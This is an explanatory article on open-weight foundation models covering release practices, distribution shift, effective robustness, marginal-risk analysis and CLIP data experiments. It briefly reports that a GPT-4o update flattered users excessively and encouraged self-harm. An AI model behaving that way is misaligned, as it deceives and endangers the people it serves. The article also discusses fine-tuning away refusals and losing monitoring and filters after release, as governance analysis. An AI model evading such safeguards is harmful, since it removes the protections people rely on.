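# Open-weight foundation models: openness, robustness to distribution shift, and governance

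## Open weights, distribution shift and control after release

An open-weight foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. A closed model stays on servers its developer chooses, and users reach it only through an interface the developer controls. Publishing the parameters affects three aims: models that keep working when conditions differ from those in training, training methods that outsiders can check and scale up, and control over how people use the models. These aims can conflict, because the same access that lets a hospital adapt a model to its own patients without sending their records to anyone also lets a fraudster train away the model's refusals.

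### Building and releasing a model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer hides part of a text or image and has the model predict it. Google trained BERT, an early language model, on sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts". The hidden part is the right answer, so nobody has to label the data, and the training set can be very large. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion of them. After training, the weights are saved as a file, and anyone with that file, the code to run it and enough hardware can use the model.

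Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also use it to add or remove behaviour. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, since the user only adds instructions or examples to the input.

A developer can publish or withhold more than the weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, each with its own parts. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish three degrees of release.

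The hosted interface is at the closed end of the release spectrum. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Fable models, for example, send and receive text, while Anthropic keeps the weights.

The middle degree of openness is to release only the weights. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The state-media article also notes that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. Programmers are used to a stricter sense of the term. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition from the Open Source Initiative, a standards body. None of them included the information about training data that the definition requires.

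Fully open models come with their training data and code as well as their weights. *Introducing Olmicro*, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) posted on 30 November 2026, presents five language models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 published the weights, training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, so a university group could repeat the run.

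How much openness a researcher needs depends on the question. Weights are enough for studying a model's internal workings, or for testing it without the safety filters that a hosted service adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that weights are not enough for tracing how a bias passes from data into a model, or for finding out whether test questions were in the training set. Closed models are also harder to study because their developers regularly retire them, after which nobody can rerun an experiment.

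Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Among models with more than 150 billion parameters, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first in November, ahead of Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z AI's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as the largest Olmicro model, so the models that outsiders can study most completely are far smaller than the ones that perform best. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level that a closed model has already reached, has averaged about four months since January 2026.

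### Three things that can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. Its developers pretrain it on images from around the world, fine-tune it on labelled examples from Nigeria, and then apply it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. Even if the model is accurate in Nigeria, it may not be in Malawi.

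A little notation helps to separate the cases. Let *f* be the model, *P* the distribution of inputs *x* and correct answers *y*, and *ℓ* the rule that scores an answer. The average error in use is then

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ *ℓ*( *f*(*x*), *y* ) ]

and after release *P*, *ℓ* and *f* can all change.

**The inputs.** A change in *P* is distribution shift in the textbook sense. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not, as with satellite images of a different landscape. In label shift, some answers become more or less common, as when an epidemic raises the share of patients who have a disease but does not change how the disease looks in each patient. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. A model with training data from before 2023 may still say that the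 footballer Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, though the correct answer is now Inter Miami.

People also use general-purpose models for tasks that no developer tested, which changes *ℓ* and usually *P* too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, includes goals and ways of interacting in a language model's conditions of use, as well as inputs, and counts even a benchmark's scoring rule as part of the distribution. A model that does well on single exam questions may do badly as an agent that has to carry a project through many steps. The book therefore treats robustness as something to keep monitoring as the system changes, rather than something to certify once.

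**The model itself.** Anyone who holds the weights can replace *f* with some other *f*′ by fine-tuning the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), or deleting some of them (pruning). Users have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Any tests Alibaba ran before release were on *f*, so their results are only a reasonable first guess for any one of these derivatives.

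This third shift arises mainly, but not only, with open weights. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through their interface, and Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can use it to weaken safety training, within limits the developer sets. A closed developer can also change or retire a model that customers depend on. Open weights are more stable for users who want a model to stay the same, because a downloaded copy changes only if its holder alters it.

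Shifts in inputs and tasks affect both open and closed models, but the models differ in who can notice the problem and who can repair it. The developer of a closed model has logs of real use and may see performance decline, whereas developers of open models generally lack such logs. However, a user in Malawi with open weights and a few hundred labeled local examples can fine-tune the model without anyone's permission.

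### Measuring robustness

Accuracy on shifted data is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because models that are better in general tend to do better on shifted data too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical models, one that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

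Their remedy is to compare how well a model does on shifted data with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They took 78 standard image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and plotted each one's accuracy on the ImageNet test against its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later attempt by other researchers to reproduce that test with new photographs. Every model did worse on the new photographs. People do about equally well on both sets, so harder pictures or wrong labels don't fully explain the drop. The points lay almost exactly on a line, so a model's accuracy on the original test predicted its accuracy on the new one very closely.

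Call the fitted relation *b*. For an ordinary accuracy *x*, *b*(*x*) is the shifted accuracy that baseline models typically reach. Then

effective robustness of *f* = (shifted accuracy of *f*) − *b*(ordinary accuracy of *f*)

The relation becomes a straight line only after a change of scale. As *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) sets out, researchers fit

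logit(*b*(*x*)) = *w* · logit(*x*) + *c*, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and choose *w* and *c* to match the baseline models. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

In an invented example, baseline models with 75% ordinary accuracy score 62% on shifted data, so *b*(75%) = 62%. A new model scores 75% on the ordinary test and 70% on the shifted one, so its effective robustness is 70 − 62 = 8 points. The plain gap between its two scores is 5 points. The two are easy to confuse because Bommasani and colleagues use "effective robustness" for the plain gap. The baseline also rises with ordinary accuracy. If the fitted slope *w* were 1, a model with 85% ordinary accuracy would need about 75.5% on the shifted data to reach an effective robustness of zero.

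A positive effective robustness score does not prove that a training method is worth using, because the method might lower both standard and shifted accuracy and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy of the same model without it. A useful method should score above zero on both measures. On one test of small changes between video frames, they found that models trained on deliberately perturbed images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

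Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic when someone has altered existing images to test a model, for instance by adding noise or artificial fog, and natural when the images are unmodified. The formula applies to both, but its results are only as reliable as the fitted line they depend on. On another set of video frames, the baseline models scattered more widely around their line, so a lead of a point or two means little there.

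The robustness formula requires one test that resembles the training data and one that does not. When a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders cannot be sure which test is which. This problem applies to most open-weight models as much as to closed ones.

### Controls a developer keeps or gives up

Some protections are part of the weights and some surround them. A built-in safeguard is one that training has put into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a crime. It goes wherever the weights go, though a new holder can try to train it away. A service-side safeguard is separate machinery around a hosted model, and a download does not include it. The developer of a closed model has both kinds, and publishing the weights costs it most of the second:

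- **Monitoring.** A host can log requests and look for signs of abuse. If someone runs the weights on their own machine, the developer sees nothing.
- **Filters.** Separate software can screen requests and answers. Someone who builds a product on open weights can add such filters, and someone who does not want them can leave them out.
- **Bans.** A company can close an abuser's account, but a downloaded model needs no account.
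- **Patches.** When a developer corrects a hosted model, every user gets the correction. With open weights it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, and the old version goes on working.
- **Withdrawal.** A company can shut a hosted model down altogether. It can also stop distributing open weights, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have.

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Kapoor and colleagues observe that such terms are hard to enforce and that malicious users can easily ignore them. Restricting who may download a model has also proved difficult. Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model in early 2023, but the weights soon spread beyond the people it had approved.

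In practice, the contrast is less sharp than the list suggests. Closed developers hold these powers "in theory", as Kapoor and colleagues put it, and a ban helps only if someone notices the abuse. Also, not everyone who downloads the largest open models can run them. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so many users will rent it from a hosting company. Artificial Analysis lists more than a dozen such hosts. They know which model they are serving, so they could monitor and filter its use, perhaps in cooperation with the developer. Smaller models can run on a user's own laptop, where no host can monitor or filter their use.

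When a developer releases a model's weights, part of the control it gives up passes to users, who can decide what the model should and should not do and can keep confidential data on their own machines. Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends largely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what closed models, existing open models and other technology already make possible.

### Kinds of evidence

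Theoretical arguments identify which effects to expect from a release and on what assumptions, but they seldom settle how large those effects are, so researchers run experiments to measure them. They can establish what causes robustness by training models that differ in one ingredient, though these models are usually much smaller than the leading ones. Fine-tuning experiments show what a modification can do to a model, but not how many people will make it. Benchmarks compare open and closed models on a common scale, but a high score may reflect familiarity with the test as well as ability. Safety tests of a single model cover only the version and the attacks that the testers tried.

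Only observation after release provides direct evidence of what people do with open models, but it misses much of their private use, which leaves few traces. Laws and company policies show what governments require and what developers have promised. Finding out whether the rules work requires the other kinds of evidence.

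## The theoretical case for and against releasing weights

If an open-weight model only repeats facts about a dangerous virus that are already on Wikipedia, it adds little to the risk of an attack, even if its answers look alarming. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework for marginal risk around such comparisons between a model and existing sources. Analysts using the framework assess one type of misuse at a time, following six steps adapted from computer security.

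### Marginal risk in six steps

Spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that seem personal to each victim, is a convenient case to work through.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst describes who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here it might be a fraudster with little technical skill who plans the scam and has a language model write the emails.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Fraudsters sent such emails before language models existed, so the analyst needs to know how much damage they already did.
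3. Describe the existing defences. Email services and operating systems block many suspicious messages, whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Estimate the marginal risk, which is the number of additional frauds that succeed because the weights are public. More emails, or better ones, matter only if they get past the filters and deceive people.
5. Ask how easily defences could improve. Email services can use AI in their filters too.
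6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. An estimate may assume, for instance, that writing the emails used to be the expensive part of the fraud.

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on what the release is compared with, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a gang without AI sends 10,000 scam emails a month, filters stop 95% of them, and 1% of the rest deceive someone, leaving 5 victims. With an open model, the gang sends 50,000 equally convincing emails and deceives 25 people, so the marginal risk is 20 victims a month compared with having no AI. But if the gang could have tricked a closed model into writing 40,000 emails, it would have had 20 victims anyway, and the open release adds only 5. If the filters then improve and stop 99% of emails, the gang is back to 5 victims even with the open model.

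Kapoor and colleagues checked Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing against the six steps. The study described the threat clearly, but it barely covered how well existing protections work and did not address how an open model would help anyone get round them. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined were incomplete. They stress that these gaps do not make the studies wrong, and the gaps are not evidence that the risk is low either.

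In their own provisional analyses from early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since anyone could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and run it on a laptop. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence in software, so that judgement needs redoing as models improve.

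The framework covers only part of a release decision because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and deals only with harms that somebody has already thought of. Analysts also need to express its results in absolute numbers. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise means far more extra deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks.

### When small steps add up

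The main objection to the framework concerns the baseline, the situation with which an analyst compares a release. Suppose each developer compares its new model with the best open model already available. A release passes if it adds no more than a tolerated amount of risk, *ε*, and the new model then becomes the baseline for the next one. After *N* releases, the added risk can be as high as

*N* × *ε*

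although every release passed. If *ε* is 1 unit of harm a year and society can bear 10, the eleventh release takes the total past the limit without failing the test.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this moving comparison a post-AI baseline. A pre-AI baseline compares every model with a world that has only the technology of, say, 2023, and it would have caught the eleventh release. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Comparing new models only with earlier ones can also make intolerable risks seem normal over time, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

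One answer is to keep the marginal test and add a ceiling on total risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) held that companies or regulators must set a stable threshold of tolerable risk before they can analyse marginal risk properly. In the example, that threshold is the 10 units. Applying it requires an estimate of total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that this is usually harder than estimating a difference, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. Using a pre-AI baseline avoids some of this difficulty, since it still requires estimating only a difference. But the baseline gets harder to apply each year, because researchers cannot observe what criminals would be doing today without AI.

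Another answer is that the steps need not accumulate, because defences may improve between releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its method, so the same model can fall above or below the risk threshold depending on how resilient the society receiving it is. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which releases open-weight models, produced the framework together. It does not assume that resilience will grow fast enough.

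A developer might also argue that withholding a model's weights would achieve nothing because somebody else will soon publish an equivalent model. Williams and colleagues examine a closely related argument, in which a company lowers its safeguards because a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. They find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator accepting this reasoning from a company after a competitor's fatal accidents. For misuse, total risk stays the same only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

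Two open models of similar size probably come closer to meeting these conditions than a closed model and an open one, because a criminal who can run one open model can usually run the other. Even then, a release by a famous company might bring a capability to people who had never heard of the more obscure model. The argument is even weaker for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people who use unsafe models.

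*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that if every developer includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The objection therefore limits the uses of a moving baseline but leaves the idea of marginal risk intact. A developer can use such a baseline to assess what its own release would change if everyone else's plans stayed fixed. A government that can influence many releases at once also needs to consider their combined effect. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers, too, periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

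### Releases that nobody can take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have recalled the copies.

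The argument from irreversibility assumes that some faults come to light after release, and that a developer can then address them for every user only if the weights are closed. It applies even if open models are faulty no more often than closed ones. Waiting also keeps both options available, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are released.

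An invented example puts numbers on this. A new model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that would cost 100 units a year. If the model is closed, its developer withdraws it after 0.1 year. If it is open, the harm persists for 0.5 year, until an equal open model would have appeared anyway. The expected costs are

closed: 0.05 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.5

open: 0.05 × 100 × 0.5 = 2.5

so openness has to bring more than 2 units of benefit to be worthwhile. More generally, if *p* is the chance of a flaw, *h* the harm per year, *w* the time to withdrawal and *L* the lag before an equal open model appears, the extra expected cost of openness is

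*p* × *h* × (*L* − *w*).

A longer lag raises this cost, but it also raises the benefit, because users gain from the release until an equal open model would have appeared anyway. The table compares the cost with the benefit at 3 and 5 units a year, leaving the other numbers unchanged.

| Lag in years | Extra cost of openness | Benefit at 3 units a year | Benefit at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
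| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

If the benefit is 3 units a year, open release does as well as keeping the model closed when the lag is three months, and worse when the lag is longer. At four months, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, it does slightly worse. If the benefit is 5 units a year, open release does better at every lag, because the benefit accumulates as fast as the expected harm and the closed model is also expected to cause some harm.

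The example leaves out a lot, including that the harm may continue after half a year. It no longer counts against this release after that point because the other model would have caused it anyway. This reasoning again measures harm against a post-AI baseline, and if many developers use it, the total harm can grow large.

The calculation also assumes that the other model would have the same flaw. An equally capable model would probably share a dangerous capability such as skill at hacking, but it is much less likely to share a quirk of training like GPT-4o's flattery. The harm from such a quirk lasts until people stop using the faulty version, which could take much more or much less than half a year. The closed developer may also be slow to notice the problem. If it took half a year, the two expected harms would be equal.

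Some partial remedies exist. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which significantly hinders casual abusers but not determined ones. Developers can also delay the irreversible step of publishing the weights, as Z.AI did when it let security partners test GLM-5.3 first.

### Power, scrutiny and privacy

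The benefits in the table are of several kinds. One is that releasing weights spreads power, since the developer no longer decides alone what a model may do. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this decision is consequential because so much information and conversation passes through such models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also credits open-weight models with distributing power and reducing single points of failure.

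Weights are only one source of power, however. Kapoor and colleagues themselves think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the market for computing hardware. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so people who adapt open models still depend on a few organisations for the next one. Open models can also create single points of failure. When many products use the same open model, they share its flaws, and Tse and colleagues note that a correction reaches each product only if its developer adopts it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treated the overall effect of open weights on market concentration as unknown.

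One argument for releasing weights is that developers will miss some flaws in their own models, and outsiders can help find them. With the weights, outsiders can use the same tools as an attacker, which makes for a more realistic test than sending prompts to a closed model. Some of what they learn also applies to closed models, because attacks that work on open models sometimes work on closed ones. This is also an argument against release, since Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

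Another reply is that publication allows scrutiny but does not ensure it, and that the developer could instead give vetted researchers access. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) evaluate other ways to pursue the objectives of open release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. However, a developer that chooses the researchers can exclude its critics. Public release prevents this, but any flaw that outsiders then find is already in every copy.

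A hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware keeps its records private and can use the model without an internet connection. But fraudsters get the same privacy, and a developer that publishes weights cannot limit that privacy to legitimate users. The privacy argument for release is strongest for small models, because an organisation that rents hardware to run a very large one still sends its data off-site.

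### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can adapt open models too. A security team can run one on its own infrastructure to look for flaws in its software, without depending on a few closed providers. Kapoor and colleagues think defenders have an inherent advantage in this work because they have better access to their own systems and can analyse signs of an attack at machine speed.

The usual reply is that attackers adapt faster. A defender has to protect against every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works. A criminal can also try a new model the day it appears, while a hospital that learns of a flaw still has to test a fix and install it on equipment in use. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say open release lowers net risk only if defensive adaptation outpaces both the growth of open models' capabilities and attackers' access to them. Bengio and colleagues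 consider the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI uncertain.

How quickly defenders can adapt probably depends on the harm. Defenders against phishing can adapt quickly because a few large email services can improve the filters that protect many people. When the flaw is in software that thousands of organisations run on their own computers, each organisation has to install the fix, and the slowest may remain exposed for a long time.

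The lag between closed and open models could give defenders a head start. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts this lag at about six months. It argues that if closed models were under control and open ones were dangerous, people would have those months to prepare with the closed models' help. The argument concerns AI systems seizing power, and the essay describes human misuse as more troubling. For misuse, the head start helps only if defenders get access to the closed models and use the time.

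It also helps only while open models stay behind the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes keeping them there as a precaution, though it grants that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood and that frontier models may pose unfamiliar risks.

### What the International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes

Bengio and colleagues conclude that releasing weights brings significant benefits for research, innovation and access, but makes safeguards easier to remove and cannot be undone. They reach no general verdict for or against open weights and make no specific policy recommendations. For models "not capable enough to be dangerous", they write, the benefits may outweigh the additional risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this conclusion in a framework for frontier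 models but omit the condition about capability, which is most in doubt for such models.

Bengio and colleagues say developers should evaluate the risks before releasing open weights, to avoid catastrophic harm. The evaluation should include the tests that closed models undergo and also account for the possibility that someone will fine-tune the model to remove its protections. They describe marginal risk as one approach to the release decision, though complex in practice, and repeat the warning that releases that seem acceptable individually can together increase total risk substantially.

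### What theory leaves to measurement

The worked example depends on the chance of a flaw, the harm it would do, the lag and the yearly benefit of openness, and theory cannot supply these numbers. The benefit matters at least as much as the lag, but Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the economic benefits of openness were largely undocumented.

Some estimates are enormous and rest mostly on judgement. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that openly releasing models able to give amateurs significant help with deadly attacks would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. Its author worries even more about a takeover by far more powerful AI, and thinks open weights could reduce that danger by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of AI. Someone who accepts both claims needs at least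 a rough estimate of how much open weights would reduce the risk of takeover before deciding whether a release does more good than harm.

Measurements of marginal risk will also be hard to combine while developers use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they have no common one. One company may compare its model with unaided people and another with a competitor's latest release, so both can report a small increase in risk without having measured the same thing.

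## Training experiments on where robustness comes from

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, lost far less accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet than earlier models did, and it was not clear why. OpenAI published the weights, so outsiders could check the result, but it kept the training data private, so they could not retrain the model with one factor changed. Most of the explanation came from researchers who trained their own versions on public data.

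### A robust model with private data

CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. For each image, the task was to match it to the right text among 32,768 candidates. The training objective, called a contrastive loss, pulled the numbers for an image and its own text together and pushed those for mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description of each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description whose numbers are closest to the image's. It can do this without training on any of ImageNet's labelled photographs.

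*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2's new photographs, while CLIP loses about 6. Years of research on robust training methods had not produced a similar improvement.

In the post announcing CLIP, OpenAI compared earlier classifiers to a student who revises only from past exam papers. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet, so it could not "cheat" in this way. To test the idea, OpenAI fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's labels. This raised ImageNet accuracy by almost 10% but did not improve average accuracy on seven other datasets that measure robustness.

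This fits the analogy but doesn't identify the cause, because CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), left the question open. There was already reason to suspect the data. In 2020, Taori and colleagues had found that, among the most accurate models, the main ones above the usual line had trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, although some models with extra data showed no such advantage. Gal (2021), in *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car*, argued that the robustness of such models depends closely on how their developers select the data, and that this could harm some applications.

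### Testing the rival explanations

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution (the kinds of images it contains), language in training, written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They measured effective robustness with ImageNet as the ordinary test. Besides ImageNetV2, their shifted tests included ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) and ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings).

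Earlier experiments had tested the effect of dataset size. When researchers trained models on random subsets of the same dataset, accuracy fell on both the ordinary and the shifted tests, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. More data of the same kind therefore makes a model more accurate without giving it effective robustness.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural captions. They traced 463,622 ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written. They then trained one set of models on the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the class labels. Both sets used the same images, so any difference in robustness had to come from the training method. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

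| Training signal | Share of images used | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Class labels | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Class labels | 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The first two rows are the most informative because their ImageNet accuracies are close. The caption model does better on ObjectNet and worse on sketches, and the two models score almost the same on the other shifted tests. Captions gave no consistent advantage, and neither method came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

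To test whether a few hundred thousand captions were too few to reveal the benefit of language, Fang and colleagues trained a new image encoder alongside the text encoder from OpenAI's released model, which had already learned from 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, and to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder fixed, but effective robustness did not increase.

Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, starting from data that does produce robust models and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a public collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They took a model that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered versions of the same picture, and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. They used that name as the label and discarded the rest of the caption.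 This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained with all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

Prompts affected accuracy but not robustness. In more than a hundred runs, the researchers varied the class names and the wording around them, sometimes inserting random words. Some prompts did increase effective robustness, but only by making the classifier much worse. A random guesser scores equally badly on every test, so the gap between a model's scores narrows as the model gets closer to guessing.

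To test the loss, they compared several contrastive methods on ImageNet photographs and found little or no effective robustness, so a contrastive loss is not enough by itself. The experiments do not rule out that the loss helps in combination with more varied images, because the YFCC model without captions also used a contrastive loss in its first stage, and a version that skipped this stage was too inaccurate for a useful comparison.

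Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution determines CLIP's robustness "almost exclusively". The evidence against language supervision as the source is strong, since it comes from experiments that added it and experiments that removed it. The evidence for the training distribution is narrower, because it rests mainly on the difference between ImageNet and one other source of data.

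### Why adding data can dilute robustness

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, extended the comparison to six public sources. They trained CLIP models on images and text from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two collections of web pages, with 5 to 15 million examples from each. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit on ObjectNet, while all six produced the same line on ImageNetV2. Wikipedia, though carefully curated, did not necessarily beat sources with minimal filtering.

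In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, training on two sources did not combine their strengths. They mixed 7.5 million examples from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, a public dataset of web images and their captions, and the mixture's line lay between the lines for the two sources. Using all 30 million available examples left the line in nearly the same place, while changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

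Their theoretical model shows how this can happen. In it, a classifier separates two classes of noisy points, and each dataset has a direction along which its classes differ. Let *θ* be the direction for the training data, *θ*₁ for the ordinary test and *θ*₂ for the shifted test, and let *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each test. For large datasets,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ *s* · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy), where *s* = *ρ*₂ cos(*θ*₂, *θ*) / ( *ρ*₁ cos(*θ*₁, *θ*) ).

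Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale much as the logit does. The number of training examples and the details of the training algorithm affect both accuracies in the same proportion, so they cancel out of the slope *s*, which depends only on the training distribution and the two tests.

In an invented example, the ordinary and shifted tests are equally noisy and their directions are 60° apart. Dataset B points in the same direction as the ordinary test, and dataset A points 20° away from it, towards the shifted test. The slope is cos 40° / cos 20° ≈ 0.82 for A and cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.5 for B. If A and B are equally strong and noisy, an equal mixture points 10° from the ordinary test and has a slope of 0.65. A model with 84% accuracy on the ordinary test would then score 79% on the shifted test if trained on A, 74% if trained on the mixture,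 and 69% if trained on B.

Diluting A with B can lower effective robustness while still improving accuracy on both tests. Suppose a developer has the A model, which scores 84% on the ordinary test and 79% on the shifted one, and doubles the training set by adding an equal amount of B. By the same formulas, the new model scores about 93% and 83%. Its effective robustness is lower only because a model trained on enough of A to reach 93% on the ordinary test would have scored 88% on the shifted one. Adding B may therefore still be right for a developer who cannot get more of A.

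Nguyen and colleagues also analysed filtering. In their theoretical setting, using a robust model to choose examples from a noisy source makes the next model more robust. LAION's makers had done something similar, keeping only pairs whose image and text OpenAI's released CLIP model rated as sufficiently similar. CLIP's public weights thus helped create the public data that researchers later used to study CLIP. LAION is therefore not a fully independent replacement for OpenAI's dataset, because its contents were chosen using OpenAI's model.

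These training sets were small beside CLIP's 400 million examples. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the lines do not depend on scale, partly because open CLIP models with at most 15 million examples follow the same robustness trend as OpenAI's. A comparison at full scale also supports the importance of the source. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list the accuracy of OpenAI's model beside that of an open replication on LAION-400M, in per cent:

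| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private data | 63.4 | 56.0 | 69.2 | 42.3 | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| LAION-400M | 62.9 | 55.1 | 73.5 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 21.6 |

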